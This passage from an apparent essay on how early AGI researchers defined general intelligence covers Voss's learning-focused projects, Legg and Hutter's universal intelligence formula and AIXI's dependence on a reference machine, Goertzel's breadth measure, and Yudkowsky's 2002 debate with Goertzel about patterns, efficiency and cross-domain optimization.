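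In early 2014 Voss founded another company, AGI Innovations, to resume the research. Its 30-month project aimed to build a new engine with a deep understanding of natural language, which had been secondary in his earlier work. By about 2019 he had a prototype whose demonstrations he considers impressive. The project then narrowed again. In *The Secret is Out*, a post from around the end of 2025, Voss says that his team added "many hand-crafted language, logic, and business rules" to make the system reliable in call centres quickly. He calls this stepping into the "Narrow AI Trap" and says he did it knowingly. The commercial versions have brought in more than $100 million.

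Twice, then, a company founded on the principle that capabilities should be learned turned to specialised work as soon as it had customers. Voss's remark about Deep Blue largely explains why. A call centre pays to have one kind of job done reliably now, and gains nothing from a system that could also learn to run a lathe. But the episode is also evidence against the 2019 engine. If the engine could have learned the work from operators in a reasonable time, as promised in the 2002 essay, the team would not have had to write the rules.

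Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Concepts is All You Need*, wrote that the field had made little demonstrable progress toward AGI in the twenty years since it got its name, and that neither AlphaZero nor ChatGPT had a clear path to it. Later evidence has counted against this judgement of statistical AI. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could work out the aims and rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, and on 96% of the levels it took fewer actions than the median person, according to test results that the AGI Society collected in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Voss could still reply that such a system does not keep accumulating what it learns, which his term "adaptive" requires.

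In late 2024 Voss returned to AGI again. His team took the commercial engine, removed all the hand-written rules and restored its vision. They now aim for a system that runs on a single off-the-shelf computer and can learn any cognitive task an educated remote worker could learn, with no more help or time than the worker would need. Voss still measures the system by what it can learn, but he now defines the goal in terms of human ability. He puts its language and reasoning at roughly the level of a three- or four-year-old, based on the company's own benchmarks and standard cognitive tests, though he gives no scores.

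About half of the twelve people on the team are what Voss calls "AI psychologists", who write the system's curricula and comprehension tests. They tailor the lessons to what the system needs at each stage, the kind of labor-intensive teaching that the 2002 essay allowed for. Voss regards this as temporary. Once the system is advanced enough, he expects it to "hit the books" largely unaided, the same phrase he used in 2005. He estimates that reaching that point would take another 18 to 24 months if he could hire about 50 more people.

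## Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter: achieving goals in many environments

Goertzel, Legg and Hutter define intelligence as success at varied goals in varied environments, whether that success comes from learning, reasoning or an enormous table of stored answers. Voss, by contrast, judged a system by how it acquired its skills. Legg and Hutter also expressed their definition as a formula, so readers can work out what it implies about particular systems.

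### Patterns and complex goals

Goertzel (2002) set out his basic terms in *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification* in March 2002, a month before his exchange with Yudkowsky, who had a rival account of pattern. He defines a pattern as a representation of something as something simpler. A process P is a pattern in a thing X if P produces X, at least approximately, and P is simpler than X. For example, the instruction "write 01 half a million times" is a pattern in a string of a million digits that alternates between 0 and 1, because it produces the string and is far shorter. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly contain hardly any pattern, because no way of specifying them is much shorter than listing them.

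A pattern has a degree between 0 and 1. Goertzel later gave a formula for this degree in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021). It is roughly the share of the thing's complexity that the pattern saves. If a string has a complexity of 1,000 bits and a 100-bit representation produces it, the degree is 0.9. The degree can change depending on which measure of simplicity one chooses.

Goertzel also defined emergence as the extra pattern that appears when two things come together. For example, an encrypted message and its key may each look random, but together they yield readable text. He considered a system's mind to be the patterns in the system plus those that emerge between it and its environment.

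Goertzel's definition of intelligence, from his 1993 book, is the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment. He suggests that "complex" can mean having a rich variety of patterns, so a city would be a complex environment but a screen of random static would not. Other things being equal, a system is more intelligent if the goals it can achieve, and the environments in which it achieves them, have greater total complexity. In 2002 Goertzel said that one could write this as equations but would have to make several arbitrary decisions. He wasn't sure the equations would add much, because nobody had yet calculated or proved anything with them.

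In their 2007 book, Goertzel and Pennachin repeated the definition and added that intelligence is about "what, not how". They accepted that some internal structures might be necessary for any sufficiently intelligent system, but thought that psychologists and AI researchers were far from showing this. They conceded that the definition is subjective, because somebody has to decide which goals and environments are complex.

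The same chapter has a more detailed list, which draws on psychologists' theories that people have several specialised intelligences as well as a general ability. To resemble human general intelligence even roughly, an AGI should be able to:

- solve problems without being restricted to a domain, in the sense that people can
- most probably, solve problems in some domains and contexts especially efficiently
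- use its general and specialised abilities together, in a unified way
- learn from its environment, from other intelligent systems and from teachers
- get better at solving new types of problem as it gains experience with them

The list adds learning, which the one-line definition doesn't mention. It also describes, to some extent, how a system works and not just what it achieves. A general program with ten specialised programs attached, all barely exchanging information, might achieve the same goals as an integrated system, but it would not be using its abilities in a unified way. Goertzel and Pennachin admitted that the list might be modelled too closely on human intelligence. They thought a machine with good enough general ability might not need specialised abilities at all, though they guessed that any AGI with resources as limited as ours would have them.

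They used a separate term, "efficient intelligence", for the ability to achieve intelligence with severely limited resources. In their example, one program scores 500 on an imaginary computer IQ test but needs 5,000 machines, and another scores 100 on a single machine. The first program is more intelligent but has less efficient intelligence, because it scores only 0.1 points per machine, compared with 100 for the second. Wang, by contrast, included limited resources in his definition of intelligence.

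### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed psychologists' definitions of human intelligence into a single statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...". They then expressed each part of this statement mathematically.

An agent is anything that receives information and chooses actions, and the environment is whatever it deals with. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, sees the result, and wins the coins if it was right. With fair coins it should always guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess. Legg and Hutter use rewards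 instead of instructions because a machine may understand language no better than a dog does. The agent therefore has to work out from its rewards what the task is.

Their measure of an agent is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
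- Υ(π), with the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward in view of everything that has happened so far.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer program could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. This length is its Kolmogorov complexity, and it depends on a chosen computer, the reference machine, that runs the program.
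- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of program.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.

The cap on total reward determines how to compare quick gains with slow ones. Suppose one agent soon finds a way to earn 0.9 a turn. Another explores for 80 turns, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 a turn. After 100 turns the quick agent is ahead by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the explorer is ahead by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward in each environment instead of choosing a general rule for how much later rewards should count. The timing of an environment's rewards then determines how much an agent gains by being patient.

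Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They chose to favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Anyone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula also fits and gives 58. If simple environments carry more weight, agents that expect simple explanations will do better on average. The unequal weights also keep the measure outside the scope of the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no method is better than any other if all possible problems count equally.

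This is close to the reverse of Goertzel's rule that, other things being equal, success in more complex environments shows more intelligence. Part of Legg and Hutter's reason is that a complex environment need not be difficult. They imagine an environment that has a very rich structure but gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so an agent that did nothing would succeed there.

The formula includes something like each of the three conditions in the definition of AGI. It covers an enormous variety of environments. The same agent has to face all of them, so no programmer can rewrite it between environments, and since nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, it usually has to learn. But the formula sets no limit on how much knowledge an agent's makers may build in, and an agent that starts with the right knowledge scores at least as well as one that acquires it, whereas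 Voss would distinguish sharply between the two.

Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a very simple learner to show that their measure ranks agents sensibly. The learner keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. It takes the action that looks best 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. It would play chess very badly, but it can exploit simple regularities in a vast number of environments where Deep Blue could do nothing useful, so it is more intelligent by their measure. They add that an agent whose table covers the last two turns would score higher, and one that also plans a step ahead would score higher still.

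### A toy case

The numbers in this example are invented, and the programs are unrealistically short. A specialist earns the full reward of 1 in one environment and 0 in all others. A generalist earns 0.5 in each of three environments.

| Agent | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist, succeeding where K = 3 | 1 × 2^(−3) | 0.125 |
| Generalist, half succeeding where K = 3, 4 and 5 | 0.5 × (2^(−3) + 2^(−4) + 2^(−5)) | about 0.109 |
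| Specialist, succeeding where K = 5 | 1 × 2^(−5) | about 0.031 |

The specialist scores higher if its one environment is simple enough, even though the generalist has some success in three. If the specialist's environment needs a program two bits longer, the specialist's score falls by three quarters and the generalist is well ahead. The formula adds up weighted success without counting domains or requiring a minimum number of them, so an agent could get the same total from a few environments or from many.

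Breadth matters because a specialist can never score more than the weight of its own environment, and that weight is tiny for anything people would build a specialist to do. This is why Deep Blue scores so badly. If the shortest description of chess took 1,000 bits, perfect play would add only a number with about 300 zeros after the decimal point before its first nonzero digit.

Medical diagnosis, driving and nearly everything else that people want an AGI for would also add almost nothing to the total, as Legg and Hutter expect the environments with short programs to contribute by far the most. They are not confident that people would score well either. They note that much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses, and that some machine learning algorithms might do better. Under this definition, a person might be less intelligent than a modest learning program. That differs considerably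 from the ordinary meaning of "intelligence", though this is no objection if the aim is to avoid taking people as the standard.

### Nobody can compute K

Finding the shortest program that describes an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of these never finish running, and no general method can identify which. K is therefore incomputable, and so is any agent's exact score.

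Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, not a test. They compare it with the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which also relies on K. Statisticians can check a sequence for many regularities but not every possible one, and nobody redefines randomness as passing the checks they can run. Similarly, one could test an agent in randomly generated environments and weight each result by the length of the environment's program.

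This is a good reply, and there was some evidence that such a test could work. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test consists of letter sequences such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m), graded by a computable substitute for K that accounts for a program's running time. Legg and Hutter call people's results on it intuitively reasonable. But test-takers only supply the next or missing letter. The test doesn't include environments that respond to their actions, which Legg and Hutter considered essential.

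### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, much as the length of a text depends on the language it is written in. Mathematicians usually ignore this because switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the program describes. For a string whose shortest program has a billion bits, a few hundred more are negligible.

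In the toy case, lengthening one program by two bits is enough to reverse the ranking. Suppose the specialist and the generalist do well in the same K = 3 environment, and on another machine that environment's shortest program takes five bits while the others stay the same. The specialist now scores about 0.031 and the generalist about 0.063, though neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew about this effect but expected it to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as people chose among simple machines. Hutter later proved with Leike, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), that without some such restriction the effect can be arbitrarily large.

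Legg and Hutter's proofs concern AIXI, the ideal agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every environment consistent with its observations, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. If AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine, no agent can score higher than AIXI.

One of the proofs is short. It uses an environment that gives no reward forever after the action AIXI takes first, and the maximum reward forever after any other first action. We can then choose a reference machine on which this environment has such a short program that it gets 99.9% of the total weight. On that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. The change of machine is small, equivalent to adding about ten bits to the program for every ordinary environment. Leike and Hutter use a related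 construction to show that any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, comes close to the maximum score on some machine.

Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural choices, but there is no accepted account of what a natural one would be. Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily the machines simulate one another, and found that the calculation has no solution. Requiring the machine to be simple by the standards of another machine doesn't solve the problem, because that other machine must also be chosen. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory of intelligence".

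Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no agent could do better than AIXI in one environment without doing worse in another. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out how little this guarantees on Earth, where agents that start with knowledge of our surroundings do better. For example, Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving, but nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. Leike and Hutter went further and proved that *every* agent is Pareto optimal across all computable environments, because whatever an agent does, some environment rewards exactly that and punishes the alternatives.

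With a bad choice of machine, AIXI can be so sure that an untried action leads to disaster that it never tries the action and never finds out whether it was right. Later work has partly fixed this. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still counts it as a weakness of AIXI but notes that making the agent explore more can reduce the problem. Exploration doesn't help anyone decide which machine to use for scoring agents, though. The formula gives a definite ranking only after somebody has chosen a machine, so the ranking depends partly on that choice and not on the formula alone.

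### Unlimited computing

If intelligence is judged only by success in achieving goals, a very crude method can count as extremely intelligent. Goertzel described one in 2002, based on Ray Solomonoff's work of the 1960s. In this system, a current program controls what the system does, and a "metaprogram" chooses the current program. The metaprogram records the system's whole history. At every moment, it checks all programs below some enormous size and calculates how likely each would have been to achieve the system's goals if the system had followed it in the past. It installs one that is both simple and successful, and replaces it when it finds a better one.

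Goertzel estimated that this would take only a few hundred lines of code, but it would need absurd amounts of memory and processing. Even if programs were limited to 1,000 bits, or 125 typed characters, the metaprogram would have to examine about 10^301 of them at every moment, far more than the around 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Hutter's AIXItl, a version of AIXI restricted to programs of limited length and running time, is computable but has essentially the same problem.

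Legg and Hutter write that they "simply do not care" whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or a huge table of precomputed answers. They consider it "either superfluous, or wrong" to add resource limits to the definition. They argue that it would be wrong because we don't normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. It would be superfluous because, if limits are an unavoidable part of reality, every real agent is subject to them anyway.

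The rat is a persuasive example, but the claim that limits are superfluous doesn't fit the formula. In the formula, agent and environment take turns, so the environment always waits for the agent. A program that takes a billion years to choose each move gets the same score as one that chooses the same moves in a second each. In a real hospital, the patient would die before the slow program acted. To account for speed, the environments would have to keep changing while the agent thinks.

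Goertzel and Pennachin also thought it odd to call AIXI unintelligent when it can solve any problem at least as well as any finite system, so they used the notion of efficient intelligence to describe its flaw. They valued Hutter's result mainly for showing that, if intelligence means maximising some function of a system's behaviour, the hard part of building an AGI is getting it to work with a practical amount of memory and time.

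*AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, a selection of mailing-list messages on Hutter's website, includes a disagreement about how much computing power general intelligence requires. One contributor, evidently Goertzel, says the general problem of intelligence cannot be solved without infinite computing resources. Another replies that the resources needed may grow slowly enough in practice to allow human-level AGI on silicon chips, but gives no calculation.

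### Goertzel's reply: degree and breadth

In a talk published in early 2007, Goertzel (2007) placed AGI between narrow AI and the "totally general" intelligence of Hutter's theory, which would require more computing power than exists in the universe. An AGI need not be able to do everything, but it should be able to enter a new situation and work out for itself how to achieve its goals there, as a person who moves to a foreign country learns the language and customs.

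In *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2010) adapted Legg and Hutter's formula to systems that are partly general and partly specialised for particular goals and environments. He replaced the formula's fixed weights with two distributions that the user supplies, one for how much each environment counts and the other for how much each goal counts in that environment. An agent's "pragmatic general intelligence" is its expected success, weighted by both distributions, over periods of time that suit the goals.

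This solves the problem that medicine and driving hardly affect the score, because the user can give them whatever weight they deserve. It also makes explicit that the score depends on somebody's choice, which Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid. If a user gives all the weight to chess, Deep Blue will have high pragmatic general intelligence, so a score is meaningless unless the distributions are reported with it.

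Goertzel's "efficient" version divides an agent's success by the computing resources it uses. This gives AIXI no credit for its infinite search, but it overrates weak agents that use few resources. An agent that scores 0.01 with one unit of resources beats one that scores 0.9 with 100 units, since 0.9 divided by 100 is 0.009. Goertzel later mentioned the alternative of treating success and low resource use as separate aims and balancing them against each other.

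Goertzel's most useful addition for defining AGI is a separate measure of breadth. It first scores how well an agent does, for the resources it uses, in each context, meaning an environment together with a goal and a period of time. It then weights these scores by the distributions and calculates each context's share of the total. Breadth is the entropy of these shares, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread. It is zero if the whole total comes from one context and highest if all contexts contribute equally.

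In the toy case, we can assume that each environment has one goal, the weights stay the same and both agents use equal resources in every environment. The specialist has a breadth of 0 whether its environment has K = 3 or K = 5. The generalist gets four sevenths of its total from the simplest environment, two sevenths from the next and one seventh from the last, which gives a breadth of about 1.38 bits out of a possible 1.58. Its total may be lower than the specialist's, but it is clearly the more general agent, and we can't tell this from Legg and Hutter's single number.

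Goertzel describes breadth as "largely orthogonal" to degree of ability. If the generalist earned 0.05 in each environment instead of 0.5, it would be just as broad. An agent that did everything equally badly would have maximum breadth, so an AGI has to do reasonably well on both measures.

The result also depends on how we divide activities into contexts. If each of a thousand chess openings counts as a separate context, and Deep Blue plays them all equally well, its breadth is about 10 bits. A system that played chess, drove cars and diagnosed diseases equally well would have a breadth of only about 1.6 bits if each activity counted as one context. To compare the two systems fairly, we would have to divide driving and medicine as finely as chess, but the formula includes no rule for doing so. The word "domain" in the usual definition of AGI is ambiguous in the same way.

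By 2021 Goertzel no longer thought that any number, or even any list of numbers, could capture intelligence as a whole. He now regards skill at achieving goals as one measurable aspect of something more open-ended. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* also rejects a single linear scale, for reasons to do with testing AI. It argues that even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and that these failures alone don't show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. An excellent result on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, doesn't show that a system has broad abilities either.

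## Eliezer Yudkowsky: a method that applies to anything is not yet general

People can apply a program that imitates evolution to almost any problem. It makes random variations of a design, keeps the better ones and repeats. The design can be a bridge, a chess program or an antenna, as long as there is a way to score the results. On most hard problems, the program will run for years and find nothing useful. In spring 2002, Yudkowsky and Goertzel disagreed on SL4 about whether such a method has general intelligence. Goertzel thought it had a wasteful kind. Yudkowsky thought it was merely "generic", meaning that people can apply it to anything but it makes few problems easier.

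Yudkowsky's chapter *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, written for Goertzel and Pennachin's book, prompted the discussion. He posted a draft to the list on 7 April. In *Singularity Institute releases 'Levels of Organization'*, a notice for the Foresight Institute's readers, he called the paper his institute's "shot" at a general theory of intelligence. Goertzel sent comments, and by 14 April the two were discussing evolution.

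Yudkowsky put evolution in the same class as search trees and artificial neural networks. Search trees work through possible moves and the replies to them, while neural networks adjust the connections between many simple units until their output improves. He said all three usually solve "a tiny fraction of special cases", which AI projects then mistake for a solution to the whole problem. Goertzel replied that any such method has a kind of general intelligence, but "the problem is that it uses too many resources". Human brains get far more general intelligence out of the same space and time.

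Goertzel and Yudkowsky largely agreed about the facts but disagreed about whether efficiency belongs in the definition. Goertzel had written a month earlier that genetic programming, which evolves programs, took days on moderately complex problems. He thought millennia "might be an optimistic estimate" for driving a real system toward complex goals, and he considered one common type of neural network even more inefficient. Neither man expected these methods to produce an AGI on the computers they had. Goertzel treated generality and efficiency as separate quantities, while Yudkowsky held that a method brings no intelligence to a problem unless it reduces the computation needed to solve it.

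### Simpler, or cheaper to compute

Yudkowsky traced his disagreement with Goertzel to their definitions of a pattern. Goertzel defines a pattern in a thing as a simpler process that produces the thing, at least approximately. Yudkowsky defines it as a useful approximation to the thing that takes less computation.

These definitions can lead to opposite conclusions. "Play out every possible game to the end and choose a move that leads to the best result" is a very short description of perfect chess. If simplicity means brevity, this description is an extremely strong pattern in perfect play. But no computer could finish running it, so by Yudkowsky's definition it is worthless.

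General intelligence then depends on how much a pattern helps with other problems. Let c(X) be the difficulty of arriving at X from nothing, and c(X|G) the difficulty for a system that already has the pattern G. Yudkowsky proposed that G contributes to general intelligence if c(X|G) is well below c(X) for a very broad range of X. Multiplication would qualify because it makes areas, prices and doses easier to work out, but a memorised chess opening wouldn't. Yudkowsky pointed out that this part works with either definition, since difficulty can be measured by the length of a program or the computing it takes.

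His version also counts the computing a system uses to apply what it knows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has a routine that checks every image for signs that a certain concept is relevant. Each check takes one unit of computing, the concept is relevant to one image in 10,000, and the AI could find it by other means using 5,000 units. The routine uses 10,000 units for each success and saves 5,000, so the AI would be better off without it, even if it is never wrong.

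Yudkowsky used program listings for the Fibonacci numbers to explain why he wrote "useful" rather than "similar". Each number in this sequence (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ...) is the sum of the previous two. Listings A and B compute the sequence in different ways. Listing D is a copy of listing C with one instruction blanked out.

He gave no code, but we can supply an example. Suppose A finds each Fibonacci number by calling itself to find the previous two, while B starts with 0 and 1 and keeps adding the last two numbers. The programs look quite different but produce the same sequence. To reach 102,334,155, forty places after the initial 0, A makes about 331 million calls and B does about 40 additions. B is therefore a pattern in A by Yudkowsky's definition, and a very good one. Now suppose C is the same as B, and D is C without its addition instruction. D shares nearly all its code with C but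 is useless as a substitute, because if the memory cell for the sum starts at zero, D prints 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 and then more zeros.

Goertzel could accept all of this. His definition doesn't specify how to measure similarity, and anyone who compares the listings' output instead of their text will find that A matches B and that D is a poor approximation of C. Yudkowsky had a deeper reason for avoiding similarity. He thought that deciding which resemblances matter is ultimately as hard as building an AI, so nobody can write down the rule in advance. He assumed instead that the patterns belong to an AI with a problem to solve, which discards misleading patterns when its attempts fail. That assumption is sensible for someone designing an AI but awkward in a definition of intelligence, because it presupposes a system that already pursues goals and can recognise failure.

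### Kasparov and Deep Blue

Yudkowsky's other example was the 1997 chess match between Garry Kasparov and Deep Blue. He argued that Deep Blue has the stronger chess pattern under Goertzel's definition, because its processes are vastly simpler than Kasparov's, but that Kasparov's patterns are enormously stronger under Yudkowsky's own definition. He wrote that the two were roughly equal in skill when Kasparov was searching 1.8 moves a second and Deep Blue was searching 2 billion.

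The figure for Deep Blue is much too high. Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, who built the machine, reported in their 2002 paper *Deep Blue* that it averaged 126 million positions a second in the longer searches of the match. The highest sustained speed they observed was 330 million, and the theoretical maximum for its 480 chess chips was only about a billion. The figure for Kasparov isn't a measurement, and IBM's publicity credited him with up to three positions a second. If we keep 1.8 for Kasparov and use the measured average for Deep Blue, the ratio falls from about 1.1 billion to one to 70 million to one. The gap is still enormous, so the argument still holds.

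A more serious problem is that Yudkowsky counted positions, while his definition is about computing. His paper says that the brain has a hundred trillion synapses and that its neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, which gives a ceiling of 20 quadrillion signals a second. To match that, Deep Blue would have had to perform about 160 million operations on each position. Real brains run far below the ceiling, and much of Kasparov's brain was busy with things other than chess. But even 1% of the ceiling would correspond to 1.6 million operations per position, which is probably more than Deep Blue's chips performed. Kasparov's chess may therefore not have taken less computation than Deep Blue's. Yudkowsky seems to have somewhat suspected this, as he wondered whether such a measure applied to Kasparov.

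The example does show that Kasparov could pick out the very few positions worth considering. Yudkowsky said that Kasparov played "the Game of Regularities in Chess", whereas Deep Blue searched actual positions. This contrast is a little too sharp, because Deep Blue's engineers had given it some 8,000 features for scoring positions, many of them regularities that chess players would recognise. The example also concerns the strength of patterns within one domain. Neither player's chess knowledge would have been much help with medicine, so we can't tell from the match which of them was more general.

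### Whose definition includes the other's?

Goertzel replied that his definition had always allowed several kinds of simplicity, including a short running time, and that Yudkowsky's account was therefore a special case of it. Yudkowsky answered on 15 April that Goertzel's definition was the special case.

Yudkowsky defined the distance between two points, P and Q, as the computing power a given system needs to get from one to the other. P might be a blank page and Q a working proof. "Useful complexity" is anything that shortens this distance when added to the system. He then defined general intelligence as "system complexity and knowledge that renders tractable a wide variety of problem spaces", along with a wide variety of areas of expertise. The definition therefore covers making expertise easier to learn as well as making problems easier to solve.

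Yudkowsky argued that brevity is useful because a solution that is simple given what the system already has is usually easy to reach. He conceded that this isn't always so, which undermines his claim. If a solution with a short description can require an infeasible amount of computation, as perfect chess does, then brevity isn't a special case of efficiency. Goertzel has the stronger position here, since his framework can accommodate Yudkowsky's definition if someone chooses the right measures of simplicity and similarity. But he leaves both choices open, and until someone makes them, his framework can't be used to judge evolution or anything else.

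In the same message, Yudkowsky called a problem "manageable" if a system can reach the hard solutions through a series of steps, each of which it can recognise as an improvement. For example, a lock with four wheels of ten digits has 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 combinations, and a thief who gets no information until the lock opens may have to try them all. If each wheel clicks when it reaches the right digit, the thief can solve each wheel separately and needs at most 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 40 attempts. Expertise can be manageable in the same way when simple skills make more advanced ones easier to learn, and Yudkowsky wanted to raise a young AI in an environment where this was true.

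### Many specialised parts

None of this rules out one simple principle that makes a great many problems tractable, but Yudkowsky argues against that possibility at length in his paper. He describes intelligence as "the complex expression of a complex set of principles" and a mind as a system of many interdependent subsystems.

The subsystems Yudkowsky describes differ from a bundle of narrow programs because each is specialised for a job inside the mind, much as the heart is specialised for supplying the body with oxygen and not for running down prey. A mind that lost one of them might stop working altogether instead of losing one skill, just as a person would die without a heart.

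The paper arranges the machinery in five levels:

- code, or the neurons in a person
- sensory modalities such as vision, with detectors for features such as edges
- concepts, which the mind learns from experience
- thoughts, which combine concepts for the occasion
- deliberation, the train of thoughts that works toward a goal

Yudkowsky's example is a triangular light bulb. When he pictured one, he saw a glass pyramid with smooth edges in less than a second. To form that image, the mind has to take the shape from "triangular" and ignore the colour or thickness of the lines, turn the flat figure into a solid one, and round off the edges because sharp glass cuts. A program that only links a symbol for "triangular" to a symbol for "light bulb" does none of this. Yudkowsky rightly said he offered the exercise as an illustration and not as evidence, since introspection can't reveal how the picture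 came about.

He also imagined researchers who didn't know how a computer adds and tried to build an expert system for arithmetic by storing every sum. For pairs of 32-bit numbers, they would need 18 billion billion entries. They would complain of a "common-sense problem" for addition, and hopeful futurists would blame the lack of computing power. If they had reproduced the lower-level rules for adding and carrying single digits, they would have needed hardly any storage. Yudkowsky believed that AI's difficulties with common sense had a similar cause, but he admitted that the analogy didn't prove it.

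Yudkowsky called the search for one underlying principle "physics envy". He suggested that AI researchers kept returning to search trees, neural networks and evolutionary programs for a mundane reason: these methods work by themselves. A researcher can write one without first building a memory or a visual system, so these methods get reused, while more elaborate designs such as Eurisko's do not. In November 1999 he had made a related complaint, blaming a "general reasoning" fallacy for keeping AI away from "domain-specific cognition for decades".

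Yudkowsky's complaint is compatible with the AGI group's usual one, that AI had become far too specialised, although the two sound opposed. The group objected to programs that could do only one job, while Yudkowsky objected to theories of the mind that had only one working part. A field could easily have both problems, and a chess program that consists mostly of search is an example.

The argument for many parts rests mainly on biology. Yudkowsky quotes the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who say that evolution has no tendency to build organisms on simple, general principles. The brain is good evidence that one general intelligence has many specialised parts, but much weaker evidence that every general intelligence must have them. Yudkowsky warns in the same paper that humans are not good examples of minds in general.

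Unlike Yudkowsky, Goertzel proposed in his book *Structure of Intelligence* (1993) that the mind solves nearly all its problems by "one general methodology", though he accepted that it also contains a huge number of special-purpose procedures. In his reply to Yudkowsky of 13 April 2002, he said that the five-level machinery was "fine for dogs and bunnies", but that human thought also needs a process that takes existing concepts apart and recombines them, as evolution does with genes. Yudkowsky doubted that people do this. Both relied heavily on introspection, and Goertzel said so openly. When Yudkowsky claimed that people pronounce only one mental sentence at a time, Goertzel replied that three of the sample sentences seemed to occur to him simultaneously.

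### Could a young AI learn from the Internet?

Goertzel thought that a young AI could learn from the Internet, and Yudkowsky thought it couldn't. This was much easier to test than their other disagreements in the exchange. Yudkowsky argued that web pages are written for people who already know what the words mean. He compared the task to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, an analogy he took from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. He thought the parts that an AI could study without knowing the meaning, such as links and directories, had too little structure to practise on. He concluded that "the tractable part is too simple to be useful", and that anything worth learning there is too complex for a beginner.

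Goertzel answered that the Internet also contains financial and biological databases. An AI could begin by trading on the markets or analysing genes, then move on to texts closely related to what it already knew, such as financial news.

In his last long reply, on 4 May, Yudkowsky described trading and gene analysis as environments utterly separate from the Internet, with different regularities. He thought that a system needs specialised machinery from the start to learn a domain from experience. He granted that if Goertzel wanted to learn every environment "using the same dynamics", it might make sense to count trading as part of the Internet, but he wrote, "I just don't think it'll work". He attributed much of the disagreement to the cultures they came from, which he called "BrainSci" and "CompSci". Goertzel had said that he and Wang settled about 75% of their differences by agreeing on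 a language. Yudkowsky guessed that doing the same would settle 25%, or perhaps 15%, of his differences with Goertzel.

### Efficient cross-domain optimization

Six years later, in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that he had thought his paper was about AI, but it really described human intelligence. A reader, Emil Gilliam, had pointed out at the time that Yudkowsky's plan for an AI used the same levels as his account of people. Yudkowsky had replied that engineers probably couldn't understand a completely alien design well enough to build it. By 2008 he considered this an excuse, and wrote that people who don't understand flight suppose that a flying machine needs feathers.

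He now started from optimization processes, meaning anything that steers the future into a small part of what is possible. People and natural selection both do this. Optimization doesn't require a particular set of internal parts, so the many-parts theory was no longer part of the definition, though it could still be true as a claim about how to build a mind.

Yudkowsky gave the new definition in *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, a post of 28 October 2008. He measured optimization power by how few of the possible outcomes are at least as good as the one achieved. If one in 1,024 is at least as good, the optimization power is 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. According to LessWrong's rerun of the post, intelligence is optimization power divided by the resources used, or by the amount of earlier optimization that went into the system.

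Suppose an engineer and an evolutionary program each find an antenna design so good that only one in a million possible designs would match it. Both have shown about 20 bits of optimization power, but the engineer tested 50 designs and the program tested 500,000, so the engineer got 10,000 times as much from each test. "Cross-domain" adds the requirement that a system can do this in many fields. Bees build hives very efficiently, but they can't build dams.

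The second way of dividing deals with systems that merely contain the answer. A program could look up the antenna design using almost no resources because somebody else had already found it, so we have to count that earlier work among the program's resources. This seems right for a lookup table, and it fits Voss's view that Deep Blue's intelligence lay in its programmers. It is much harder to apply to people, whose brains are the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection. Nobody knows how to count that selection, and if we could, people might not look efficient either. Dividing by resources also overrates weak systems that use few resources, as Goertzel's "efficient" measure does.

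The 2008 account also brought Yudkowsky closer to Goertzel, though neither seems to have remarked on it. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky lists "cross-domain generality" among the concepts that apply to both natural selection and intelligence. Evolution produced wings, eyes and immune systems, but it is stupid by human standards because it needs so many generations and deaths to do so. Goertzel had said in 2002 that evolution was general but used too many resources, so the remaining difference is whether to call such a wasteful process "intelligence".

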